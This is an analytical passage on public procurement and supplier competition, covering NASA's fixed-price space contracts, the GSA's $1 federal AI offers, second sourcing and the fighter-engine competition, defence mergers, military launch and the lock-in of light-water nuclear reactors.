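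Zapata, a cost analyst at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, thinks the programme significantly improved affordability but warns against careless comparisons. He quotes NASA's admission that it was difficult to determine exactly why the rocket cost so much less than predicted. The partnership may have helped by reducing NASA's oversight and the company's overheads, or the lower cost may have been unrelated to the contract.

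Nobody built a second Falcon 9 on cost-plus terms, so the comparison is between a real rocket and a hypothetical one. In the model, switching from traditional to commercial assumptions removes $2.3 billion of the $3.7 billion gap between the highest estimate and the $300 million. If the model is right, the way NASA and its contractors usually work explains more than half of the gap. The rest would come from SpaceX itself or from errors in the model. Neither part of the gap shows the effect of the fixed price alone, because NASA also changed its oversight and who owned the vehicles.

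The famous ratio also leaves out the Dragon capsule, which took most of the development money. Zapata puts development costs, in 2017 dollars, at $360 million for the Falcon 9 and $660 million for the capsule. No similar model estimate exists for Dragon. The programme's full cost also includes the money paid to Rocketplane Kistler, since an agency that backs risky companies should expect some to fail.

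Comparisons with the Shuttle depend heavily on how often it would have flown. Zapata estimates that flying the Shuttle twice a year to meet the same requirement would have cost about $272,000 per kilogram of cargo, compared with $89,000 for SpaceX and $135,000 for Orbital. With five flights a year and average loads, the Shuttle's cost falls to $96,000, which is less than Orbital's. Two flights is the fairer assumption, because NASA did not need the extra cargo. On that assumption, though, part of the saving came from NASA being able to buy cargo delivery in small amounts, rather than from cheaper rockets.

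### Commercial crew and the limits of fixed prices

NASA used fixed prices again for the harder job of carrying astronauts. In September 2014 it signed contracts worth up to $4.2 billion with Boeing, which had decades of experience in human spaceflight, and $2.6 billion with SpaceX. SpaceX flew its first astronauts in May 2020. Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station on its first uncrewed test in 2019. It carried two astronauts there in June 2024, but thruster problems led NASA to send it back empty and bring the astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule.

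By early 2025 Boeing had recorded losses of about $2 billion on Starliner. Under cost-plus terms, taxpayers would have paid most of that. A start-up with the same losses would probably have gone bankrupt, and NASA would have lost its second supplier altogether.

The two companies had the same customer and similar terms, so the contract type cannot explain why SpaceX did so much better. SpaceX had the advantage of already flying a cargo capsule that NASA had helped pay for. The crew programme is therefore a better example of how one public award prepares a firm for the next than of how fixed prices bring in newcomers.

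In 2019 NASA's inspector general reported that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above its original fixed prices, partly to keep the company in the programme as a second supplier. Even under a fixed-price contract, a company can ask for more money if the government is afraid to lose it.

Losses like Boeing's make firms wary of the next contract. In October 2023 Boeing's finance chief told investors that the company did not intend to sign more fixed-price development contracts. In 2024 Collins Aerospace pulled out of a fixed-price contract to develop spacesuits for the station, which left NASA with one supplier, Axiom Space.

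Fixed prices are most likely to drive firms away when nobody has built anything similar and the government is the only customer. SpaceX could hope to recover its investment in the Falcon 9 by launching commercial satellites and, later, military ones, but a spacesuit has few buyers besides the government. A fixed-price competition for such a product may attract only firms with very wealthy owners, such as Blue Origin. An agency that wants more bidders can reimburse firms' costs during the early design work and fix the price once the design is settled. It can also divide the project into milestones small enough that a newcomer could survive a cost overrun on one.

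### Federal AI for $1 or less

In 2025, by contrast, the leading AI companies offered the US government their products for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, arranged the deals under a programme called OneGov. The first, which GSA (2025) announced in August, made OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise available for a year at $1 per agency. Competitors soon followed. The table shows those first offers alongside the prices GSA listed in late 2026.

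| Product | Promotional price per agency | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | $1 | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude | $1 | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google's Gemini | $0.47 | Same price until February 2027 |
| xAI's Grok | $0.42 | Same price until March 2027 |
| Perplexity's AI search service | $0.25 | Same price until March 2027 |

Commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, according to *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025). At those prices, an agency with 10,000 users would have paid between $2.4 million and $4.2 million a year. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reported that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people.

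GSA (2026) credits the AI deals with saving about $1.4 billion. That is $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees it counts, close to the highest commercial price of a one-year subscription. Agencies would be very unlikely to have bought that many subscriptions at full price, so the true saving is probably much smaller.

The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI switched to charging by the token, a small unit of text used to measure model usage, and waived its $15 monthly fee per user (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then made the same switch. Neither company requires a minimum purchase. Agencies may still struggle to budget for the change because a few heavy users can account for much of the bill, according to an analyst quoted in *GSA expands OneGov agreement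 with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Google kept its price at 47 cents and has extended its offer twice (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

The clearest sign of lock-in came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. Shortly before the $1 offer ended, the department said it planned to buy Claude without an open competition, arguing that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarising (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Alder that this looked like an admission of dependence, since the department was describing fairly general chatbot services.

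The same department also provides evidence against strong lock-in, since it could evidently switch when it had a strong enough reason. Earlier in 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department began moving a chatbot at the Food and Drug Administration from Claude to Gemini. It described the new Claude award as a stopgap until it could hold a competition with several winners.

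### Whether small rivals could match the offers

A small firm could match a $1 price for one agency more easily than for the whole government. Suppose each user costs $5 a month in computing. An agency with 10,000 users would cost the firm $600,000 a year, which a well-funded start-up might treat as a marketing expense. A million users, roughly the number OpenAI says it has across federal, state and local government, would cost $60 million. That is less than 0.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue but about two-thirds of all the money that Smack Technologies, the defence start-up, has announced raising. The $5 is an assumption, but the gap between the two companies is so large that the burden would be far heavier for Smack even if the figure were different. The deals mainly excluded firms without investors willing to fund the losses. Some smaller companies could still compete, and Perplexity, which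 is far smaller than Google, offered a lower price.

Ask Sage, a small competitor that sells agencies a platform for using generative AI, tried to stop the agreements by filing protests with GAO in August 2025. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, complained that the government had no clear idea what it would pay in the second year, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Ask Sage also argued that the products lacked the necessary security approvals and that the prices would lead to lock-in.

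GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) dismissed the ChatGPT protest that December without deciding whether the price was fair. GSA had made the offer by changing an existing contract with a reseller, Carahsoft, and GAO generally does not review such changes. GAO makes an exception for changes that go beyond the original contract, but only an actual or prospective bidder for that contract can invoke it. Ask Sage sold its own products through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier to the contractor rather than a bidder. A newcomer that reaches the government through a reseller may therefore be unable to challenge a rival's price on the same contract.

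GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business in October 2026, more than a year after the ChatGPT deal, according to *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026). The firm is offering discounts on software licences and pilot projects.

### Predatory pricing or an ordinary trial

Selling below cost is usually legal. Under the test the US Supreme Court set in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* in 1993, a competitor alleging predatory pricing has to prove that the seller charged less than an appropriate measure of its own costs and was likely enough to recover its losses later by charging above competitive prices. The Court did not say which measure of cost to use, but lower courts often use average variable cost, meaning the costs that rise with output, divided by the number of units. European Union law is stricter on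 dominant companies. It presumes that their prices are abusive if they are below average variable cost, and it does not require proof that the companies could recover their losses.

The $1 offers would probably meet the first part of the American test, because $1 cannot pay for the computing that thousands of employees use. The second part would be much harder to prove, because at least five companies made similar offers and any one that later charged too much could lose its customers to the others. OpenAI and Anthropic have since set government prices well below their normal ones. Those discounts could become less valuable if list prices rise, but so far the government prices look nothing like monopoly prices.

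GSA presents the offers as trials. Its acting procurement chief, Laura Stanton, said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. This is plausible because software companies often give away trials, and officials could compare several models for a few dollars before spending millions on one. OpenAI's offer did not renew automatically, so an agency could stop using the product.

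But a year is a long trial, and employees who have built their work around a tool may not want to give it up. Tillipman calls this behavioural lock-in and argues that agencies have the most bargaining power before it sets in. US procurement rules cover this problem as "buying-in", which means bidding below cost in the hope of making up the loss on later orders. The rules do not ban such bids, but they direct officials to prevent suppliers from recovering their losses that way.

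The offers were therefore probably not predatory under American law, but they could still have kept new firms out. The American test protects buyers from paying monopoly prices later. If four or five large developers keep competing, agencies may get good prices for years while smaller firms never win a first customer. An agency that wants to give those firms a chance could accept a free trial but limit it to a few months and part of its staff. It could also require the supplier to state its price for the following years before the trial begins, which would give a small competitor a real price to bid against.

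## Deciding how many suppliers to keep

An agency that has found one good supplier must decide whether to pay to keep a second supplier of the same or an equivalent product, a practice called second sourcing. This usually costs more at first, because the agency pays for two production lines and two sets of early mistakes. Later, the agency can shift orders towards whichever company offers the better deal, which gives both a reason to hold down prices and fix faults. Second sourcing may be a newcomer's only way into a market after an incumbent has won the first order.

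### The theory of the second source

Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second sourcing and the experience curve*, modelled the procurement of a weapon that one firm develops and begins to produce under contract. The government then holds an auction in which another firm bids against the developer for the remaining units. The developer has the advantage of experience, and the government does not know its true costs. If the government paid whatever cost the developer reported, an efficient developer would overstate its costs. But the government can also buy a different, costlier system. Under the contracts that Anton and Yao find cheapest for the government, it credibly threatens to stop production of the new system if the developer reports high costs. So the government's bargaining power comes from this other system as well as from the rival bidder.

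Splitting an order doesn't guarantee that the two suppliers will compete. Suppose officials always give 60% of the units to the lower bidder and 40% to the higher one. Each company knows it will sell something even at a high price, so both may do better by bidding high. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* suggests, on theoretical grounds, that this temptation to collude is strong unless the bidders are unsure of each other's costs. They are more likely to be unsure when the technology is sophisticated and production has only just begun. However, *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* finds that split orders reduce the expected total cost in some cases, using a two-period model that includes learning and the cost of entry.

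### When a second supplier pays for itself

If a product has the same 20% learning curve as in the earlier examples and the incumbent's first unit cost 100, its sixteenth cost about 41. A newcomer on the same curve would spend about 892 on its first sixteen units. Sixteen units at the incumbent's current cost would come to 655, so bringing in the newcomer costs 237 more.

If the agency then buys 100 more units at 41 each, it will spend about 4,100. Competition has to cut that price by about 6% to recover the 237. The table shows how the required cut changes with the assumptions.

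| Assumptions | Price cut needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Cost stays at 41, 100 later units | 6% |
| Same, but the later units arrive over ten years and the agency discounts at 5% a year | 7.5% |
| Cost stays at 41, only 20 later units | 29% |
| Both firms keep learning and split 100 later units equally | 30% |

Discounting matters because the agency pays the extra 237 now and collects the savings over many years.

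Further learning matters much more. If the incumbent remained the only supplier, it would make its next sixteen units for about 576, so giving them to the newcomer costs 316 extra instead of 237. It would then make the 100 later units for about 2,490. Two firms making 50 each would spend about 3,105, or 615 more, because each gains experience more slowly. The two extra costs add up to 931, which is 30% of what the two firms would spend on the later units.

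No firm can sell at 30% below cost for long, so savings that large would have to come from cutting excess profit or waste out of the sole supplier's price, or from firms learning faster under pressure. The added cost of splitting an order may actually be smaller, because experience explained only about half of the fall in costs in Lafond and colleagues' wartime data, and a newcomer might copy some of the incumbent's methods. Still, a second production line is hard to justify on price alone when the agency expects to buy only a few dozen units.

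### How many firms to keep in a research contest

Keeping competing suppliers costs less before production starts, because a prototype costs less than a factory. *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests* (Bhattacharya, 2021) examines how many firms the US Navy should fund in its SBIR competitions.

An earlier draft, Bhattacharya (2018), describes the process. Several firms each receive about $80,000 for six months of preliminary work on the same problem. The Navy aims to give about 40% of them a second award, typically around $1 million for two years, to build and test prototypes. Almost always, at most one firm then gets a contract to deliver the product, and many contests end without one.

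The Navy has not experimented with different numbers of contestants, so Bhattacharya estimated the effects with a model. A $10 million delivery contract implies that the firm can deliver the product for less than $10 million and that the Navy values it at more. Firms that expect to produce something more valuable have reason to spend more on research. Bhattacharya used these patterns to estimate the products' values and costs, then simulated other ways of running the contest.

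Inviting more firms into the later stages of the Department of Defense's research contests would raise total surplus by 25%, according to Bhattacharya's summary for Microeconomic Insights. Total surplus is the value of the product minus the cost of research and delivery. Late competition is valuable because the prototype stage is more uncertain than the preliminary work, so an extra attempt has a good chance of succeeding where others fail. But the Department would be better off with about half the current competition, because it pays for every contestant's research while the firms keep about half of the surplus they create.

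These estimates depend on the model and on the narrow military products the Navy was buying. If they are roughly right, an agency that looks only at its own budget will eliminate firms too early. The same conflict could arise in elimination contests for AI developers, where each extra finalist would cost far more than $1 million.

### The fighter-engine competition of the 1980s

The US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters originally used versions of one engine, Pratt & Whitney's F100. In some conditions it stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight, which was especially dangerous in the single-engine F-16. It also wore out quickly. According to Camm's case study for the research organisation RAND, *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, the Air Force and the company could not agree on who should pay to fix these problems.

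General Electric had lost the competitions to power the F-14, F-15 and F-16, which shut it out of the US market for fighter engines. In 1975 it used its own money to develop a demonstrator, drawing on its engine for the B-1 bomber. The Air Force began funding limited development in 1979 and full development in 1982, while also paying Pratt & Whitney to improve its F100 engine. Neither engine needed much new technology. Both companies accepted fixed-price contracts for nearly all the work and delivered on schedule without overruns.

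In 1984 the Air Force decided to buy fighter engines from both General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The Air Force expected to recover the difference in later competitions, and it also wanted more responsive contractors and protection against a break in production. GAO considered the decision reasonable.

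The companies then competed every year for a share of the orders. This competition became known as the Great Engine War, which the Congressional Research Service (2006) dates from 1984 to 1994. The table shows the split in four of those years.

| Fiscal year | General Electric | Pratt & Whitney |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 54% | 46% |
| 1987 | 205 engines (56%) | 160 engines (44%) |
| 1988 | 147 engines (45%) | 181 engines (55%) |
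| 1990 | 93 engines (40%) | 138 engines (60%) |

GE's fiscal 1987 win was its third in a row, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Still Top Engine Builder for Air Force*. Pratt & Whitney took the lead the next year, when the two companies shared about $1 billion in orders, the paper reported in *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders*. Neither company's share fell below 40% in these years (the 1990 figures are in *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*), so both kept enough work to stay competitive, but a ten-point swing was still worth about $100 million.

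### What the engine competition saved

Sullivan (2007) reported in *Defense Acquisitions*, testimony on behalf of GAO, that the Air Force spent nearly 30% less than its baseline estimate on buying the engines in the first four years, and about 21% less over their whole life. Those savings would be exaggerated if the baseline was too high. In *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*, an Institute for Defense Analyses study, Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues (2012) instead compared prices with what a sole supplier would have charged if earlier price trends had continued. They found savings of 11% to 18% on purchases for this competition and another over a Navy fighter engine, before subtracting the cost of lost learning.

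Savings of that size would cover the cost of a second supplier in the simplest version of the worked example, but not in the version where both firms keep learning. But the Air Force cared more about reliability than price, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009).

The new engines were about twice as good as the old ones on reliability and maintenance, according to a 1990 chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability*. It is less clear that competition was the reason. Woolsey and colleagues point out that the engines were no more reliable than two others from the same period that had no competitor. The Air Force had also introduced tougher testing in the 1970s, which may explain much of the improvement. Camm reports that participants thought the companies would have designed the same engines even without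 the required warranties.

The evidence on Pratt & Whitney's behaviour is stronger. The company had been slow to correct faults and had charged high prices for spare parts, but observers generally agree that it became more responsive once the Air Force could buy from GE. The Air Force also obtained warranties and rights to technical data for spare parts.

GE was not a typical entrant, because it was already a major engine maker and much of the development for its fighter engine had happened in the bomber programme. A start-up would have needed far more public money to reach the same point, so the example is better evidence for helping an established firm enter a neighbouring market than for helping a new company.

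### The dispute over a second F-35 engine

The same two companies were later involved in a dispute over the F-35 fighter. Pratt & Whitney was developing the main engine, and GE was developing an interchangeable one with Rolls-Royce. Analysts disagreed widely about how much money competition would have to save to justify funding both engines.

Sullivan put the extra cost of a second engine at $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, on top of $53.4 billion for Pratt & Whitney's engine alone. Savings of 10.3% would cover it if one company won 70% of the orders. If the companies split the orders equally, the required saving would be 12.3%, because an equal split loses more of the savings from learning. Woolsey and colleagues put the extra cost at $8.8 billion, and concluded that competition would have to cut purchase prices by 40% to cover it. If the companies also competed for maintenance and support,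 the required saving fell to 18%.

Much of the difference comes from maintenance. Sullivan assumed that supporting two kinds of engine would cost no more than supporting one, and applied the savings to support as well as purchases. Woolsey and colleagues estimated that a second design would add $4.6 billion in support costs, including separate engineering teams and software. Their higher figure seems more realistic, since two designs need two sets of spare parts. But neither calculation includes the value of being able to keep flying if a fault grounds every engine of one type. That protection could be worth a great deal, because the department expected the F-35 to dominate its fighter fleet.

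The Department of Defense cancelled the second engine in 2011. In most fields, the department never reaches the stage of comparing rival products in production. A report by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) found very few formal production competitions between closely substitutable systems in roughly 25 years.

### Consolidation after 1993

When defence budgets fell after the Cold War, the number of large contractors fell too. At a dinner in 1993, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry urged industry executives to merge their companies, according to a newspaper account quoted in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020). *Sustaining Critical Sectors of the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Watts and Harrison, 2011) describes the dinner as an example of a hands-off policy, because officials left the companies to deal with their own excess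 capacity. Neither source describes anyone working out how many suppliers each field needed.

Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997, Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon acquired the defence businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments. The five largest contractors' share of defence contract spending rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000.

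Carril and Duggan studied what this did to procurement in 97 categories of goods and services between 1985 and 2001. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of all firms' squared percentage market shares, which is 10,000 in a monopoly. A merger between two firms with 10% each raises the index by 200 points, because their contribution to it rises from 10² + 10² = 200 to 20² = 400.

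Concentration can also rise for other reasons, such as one firm inventing a better product. To isolate the effect of the mergers, Carril and Duggan calculated how much each would raise the index based only on the firms' market shares before the merger. Lockheed and Martin Marietta both sold guided missiles, so their merger implied a rise of about 210 points in that category. Lockheed sold almost no guns or similar weapons, so the implied rise in that category was about one point. If the mergers changed government purchasing, the change should have been larger for missiles than for guns.

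A merger that raised the index by 200 points increased the share of spending awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. It also moved about 5% of spending from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts. As a check, Carril and Duggan looked at categories that a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman would have affected if the government had not blocked it, and found no similar changes.

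Both changes make entry harder, because newcomers cannot bid on contracts awarded without competition and cost-plus terms deter many start-ups. New suppliers also did not clearly replace those lost to mergers. Concentration rose slightly more than the mergers alone would predict, although the estimate is also consistent with no additional rise.

However, Carril and Duggan found no clear evidence that the mergers raised costs. Spending fell in the most affected categories relative to others. Across 194 major weapons programmes, costs at the merged companies changed in much the same way as costs elsewhere. Carril and Duggan suggest that the government kept prices down because it was often the only customer and could punish a supplier in later competitions for overcharging. This is plausible, but the contract data do not show how many units the government bought, so lower spending could mean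 smaller orders instead of stable prices. The study also did not measure whether the merged firms became less inventive.

The harm may appear only when the government wants something new. Watts and Harrison write that Britain began developing a class of nuclear submarines in 1997 and discovered five or six years later that no British company had all the necessary design and production skills. Britain turned to General Dynamics Electric Boat in the United States for help. The United States might have no ally to help it in the same way, and in 2011 Watts and Harrison thought it already had only one or two lead contractors for fighters and for reconnaissance satellites.

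### From two launch companies to one

Consolidation went further in military space launch than in most fields. In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the only two companies launching medium and heavy satellites for US national security, proposed to combine their launch businesses as United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Federal Trade Commission, which reviews mergers, concluded that this would create a monopoly and probably harm competition, but approved the deal 5–0 in October 2006.

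According to Kovacic's *Competition Policy Retrospective*, the Department of Defense had asked for approval because it expected a single team to launch more reliably than two. This is a learning-curve argument applied to failures instead of costs. When a satellite is far more valuable than its rocket, a small improvement in reliability can be worth more than a lower launch price. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) argue more generally that policies to promote competition for defence contracts should take account of poor performance as well as lower prices.

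Kovacic was one of the five commissioners and voted for the deal, so his article partly assesses his own decision. The article reports that officials from the department and NASA promised orally to help new launch companies, especially SpaceX, enter the market. The commission did not make these promises a condition of approval. In its published analysis, it was pessimistic about entry because the government bought launches only from firms with an established record, which SpaceX still lacked.

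ULA had completed 140 launches without a failure by the end of July 2020, but nobody can know whether Boeing and Lockheed Martin would have done as well separately.

### How SpaceX entered military launch

NASA's cargo contracts gave SpaceX the flight record that military buyers wanted. In 2011 the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, agreed on how to certify new launch companies. The Department of Defense then planned to let companies compete for as many as 14 launches. But in December 2013, before SpaceX was certified, the Air Force committed to buying 36 rocket cores from United Launch Alliance (ULA) without competition.

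SpaceX sued in April 2014, arguing that the Air Force should have let it compete. It dropped the case in January 2015 after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition, and the Air Force certified the Falcon 9 that May. A month later, a Falcon 9 broke up while carrying cargo for NASA, which showed that certification had not removed the risk of using a newer rocket.

In 2016, SpaceX won its first competitive military launch contract, to launch a GPS satellite for about $83 million. ULA had not bid, so the government still had no competing offer. The government divided launches between the two companies in a more lasting way in 2020, when it chose ULA for about 60% of the next group and SpaceX for about 40%.

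By 2025 the order had reversed. In April the US Space Force, which had taken over military launch, announced how it expected to divide 54 missions among suppliers over five years.

| Company | Expected missions | Share of missions | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | 52% | $5.9 billion |
| ULA | 19 | 35% | $5.4 billion |
| Blue Origin | 7 | 13% | $2.4 billion |

These shares give a Herfindahl index of about 4,100, compared with 10,000 when ULA was the only supplier. The Space Force's first assignments, for fiscal year 2026, were less balanced. SpaceX got five missions and ULA got two, which gives an index of about 5,900. Seven missions are too few to establish a trend, and Blue Origin was due to start later.

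### Whether SpaceX is the new dominant supplier

SpaceX is now the leading military launch company and dominates American launch as a whole. In 2024 it launched 134 Falcon rockets, most of them carrying its own Starlink satellites, while ULA launched five rockets. The government helped SpaceX survive its early years, but the company's own demand for launches has since given it a bigger lead in experience than any military order could.

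Unlike ULA after 2006, SpaceX still has a competitor for Space Force launches. Having two suppliers let the Space Force move GPS satellites to the Falcon 9 when ULA's new Vulcan rocket was late. The Falcon 9 launched one in December 2024 and another in May 2025. The Space Force will need a second supplier again if the Falcon 9 has a serious fault.

The 2025 awards give a rough idea of what that protection costs. The expected value per mission is about $210 million for SpaceX, $285 million for ULA and $340 million for Blue Origin. If all the missions were alike, buying all 54 from SpaceX at its average price would save about $2.3 billion. But the missions differ in difficulty, so the premium could be much larger or smaller. SpaceX also set its prices knowing that it had competitors. On these figures, keeping all three companies saves the Space Force money if SpaceX would have charged at least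 a fifth more without competitors.

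## Avoiding early commitment to one design

An agency can keep several suppliers and still end up with only one kind of technology. In the 1960s and early 1970s, American electricity companies could order a nuclear reactor from Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox. All four sold light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from the core and slows the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Firms whose designs used helium, liquid sodium or heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) sold very little beyond government-backed demonstration plants. Light-water reactors owed much of their early lead to the US government, which had ordered them for submarines and then for the country's first large nuclear power plant.

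### The state monopoly and its partial opening

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prevented private entry. It created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, and gave it a monopoly on reactor fuel materials. The Act also made all information about nuclear technology secret unless the government declassified it, and barred patents on reactors. In practice, a company could learn to build a reactor only by working for the AEC or the armed forces.

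Congress loosened these rules in 1954. According to *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history written for the Department of Energy (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), the AEC could now license private power plants, and companies could see restricted data and patent their inventions, but the AEC remained the only producer of fissile material. The law treated all designs alike, but some companies had an advantage because they had already gained years of experience as government contractors.

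### How the Navy chose water

A reactor needs no air, so it can power a submarine underwater for long periods. Admiral Hyman Rickover's team developed a pressurised-water reactor for the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, which Congress authorised in July 1951 and the Navy launched in January 1954. The reactor's water shielded the crew from radiation. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in its second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, but replaced it with a pressurised-water reactor after a few years. These details come from *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (Rofer, 2015), an essay by a former Los Alamos chemist.

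The civilian programme adopted the Navy's reactor design to save time. In December 1953 President Eisenhower promised to promote peaceful uses of nuclear power, and the fastest way to keep the promise was to adapt a reactor that Rickover's team was designing for an aircraft carrier. The result was the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania. According to *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990), the AEC had wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction, and Westinghouse and GE had finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

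The Navy's choice explains Westinghouse's design better than GE's. GE's commercial reactors let the water boil inside the core, an approach the AEC began testing in Idaho in 1953. GE and a California electric utility built their own test reactor of this type in 1957.

### The Power Reactor Demonstration Program

The AEC's Power Reactor Demonstration Program, which began in 1955, invited electricity companies and reactor makers to propose plants of many types, not just water reactors. In the first round, the AEC paid for research and supplied the fuel for seven years, while the companies financed the plant. In the second round, which was for small plants, the AEC paid for the reactor and owned it. The table shows what happened to the main alternatives to light-water reactors.

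| Plant | Design | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallam | Sodium coolant, graphite to slow neutrons | 1962 | Equipment failures; the AEC abandoned the design in 1964 |
| Piqua | Organic liquid | 1963 | Started two years after construction ended; the AEC dropped the design the same year |
| Fermi 1 | Sodium-cooled breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses | 1963 | Partial meltdown in 1966; never entered commercial operation |
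| Carolinas-Virginia | Heavy water | 1963 | Delays and operating problems |
| Peach Bottom | High-temperature gas | 1967 | Opened after the rush of orders for water reactors had begun |

In August 1962 the AEC changed its terms and offered to cover up to 10% of the cost of large plants, by funding research before construction, if they used "proven technologies". Almost no design except light water could meet that condition, because most of the rival plants had not yet started. This round produced only one plant, a pressurised-water reactor.

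### The fixed-price plants of 1963

In 1963 GE agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey on a turnkey basis, delivering a complete plant for a fixed price. It promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Cowan notes was 60% below the cost the AEC had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. The two companies sold about 14 plants this way and lost heavily on them before ending the offers in mid-1966.

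Electricity companies then ordered another 44 plants in a year and a half, even though they now had to pay for any overruns themselves. Very little evidence supported these orders. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had operated for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed to produce 926 megawatts. About 45 electricity companies had ordered or built nuclear plants before Oyster Creek began operating commercially in late 1969.

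The government did not pay for the turnkey losses, so public orders cannot be the only cause of what followed. But only companies as large as GE and Westinghouse could afford such losses, and both were selling designs that public programmes had helped to develop. Of the 14 companies that built or proposed power reactors, only four became commercial suppliers. Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox got their first orders just after the turnkey period, with reactors based on Westinghouse's design. New suppliers could therefore still enter the market, but only by using the winning technology.

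### Cowan's argument for lock-in

Cowan uses this history to argue that a market can settle on an inferior technology even if every buyer chooses sensibly. This can happen when a technology has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people use it. Costs fall as builders gain experience, and each new plant also shows buyers how well the design works. Cowan cites Martin Zimmerman's estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and that completing the second cut it by a further 4%.

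The Navy's programme gave light water reactors a head start by building up experience with them before a civilian market existed. When other designs were ready, buyers had to compare a familiar reactor with one whose early problems had yet to be found and fixed. Each time they chose the familiar reactor, the gap in experience widened, until light water was entrenched.

Suppose a first water reactor costs 100 and a gas reactor would cost 10% less at the same stage of development. By Zimmerman's percentages, the third water reactor would cost about 84.5. The first gas reactor would cost 90, so a company that wants one plant would choose the water reactor. If the cost of gas reactors fell at the same rate, three of them would cost about 245 in total, compared with 253 for three more water reactors. But a company buying a single plant would not pay extra so that its competitors could buy cheaper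 ones later.

Uncertainty about which design is best makes this worse. In earlier work, Cowan compares choosing a design to playing a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different rates. A player who does well on one arm may never try the others often enough to discover that one of them pays better.

The commitment to light water reactors also spread to Europe. American subsidies for reactors there covered only types tested in the United States, which helped Westinghouse, GE and their European subsidiaries. European buyers took the wave of American orders as proof that light water worked, and American companies were reassured when Europeans gave up their own gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors. Barrientos's *Westinghouse PWR* traces nearly two-thirds of all reactors built worldwide to Westinghouse's early design.

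Construction costs in the United States did not fall as the industry gained experience, which fits poorly with one part of the argument. Gillespie and colleagues report that, after inflation, average costs rose 440% between plants begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1974–75, as plants grew larger and more complex, safety rules tightened and construction took longer. Learning may still have made each plant cheaper than it would otherwise have been, as Zimmerman's estimate implies. But falling prices cannot explain why light water reactors stayed ahead. Better explanations are buyers' expectations and a workforce and regulator that knew only one technology well.

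### Whether light water was inferior

Cowan's most disputed premise is that light-water reactors were worse than the alternatives. He calls a technology "superior" if its survival would have brought the greatest net benefit. Nobody can observe that directly, because gas and heavy-water reactors never received as much development.

The best available evidence is the reactors' operating records. Heavy-water reactors, which Canada continued to develop, had a better record than light-water reactors up to 1987, and Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s. Cowan acknowledges that these comparisons do not adjust for differences in regulation. Light water does much better when each country is given equal weight, largely because Belgium and Sweden ran their plants so well, but heavy water still does better. Reliability is also only one of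 the factors that determine the cost of electricity.

Gillespie and colleagues argue instead that light water won because it was the most economical and reliable design in the AEC's own trials. The failures at Hallam, Piqua and Fermi support this view. A late start also does not explain sodium's loss, because a sodium-cooled reactor produced the first nuclear electricity in 1951, two years before the AEC started its first water-cooled power reactors. But by the time the demonstration plants were running, light water had benefited from the Navy's money and experience, so its better results in the trials could reflect a better design or more development.

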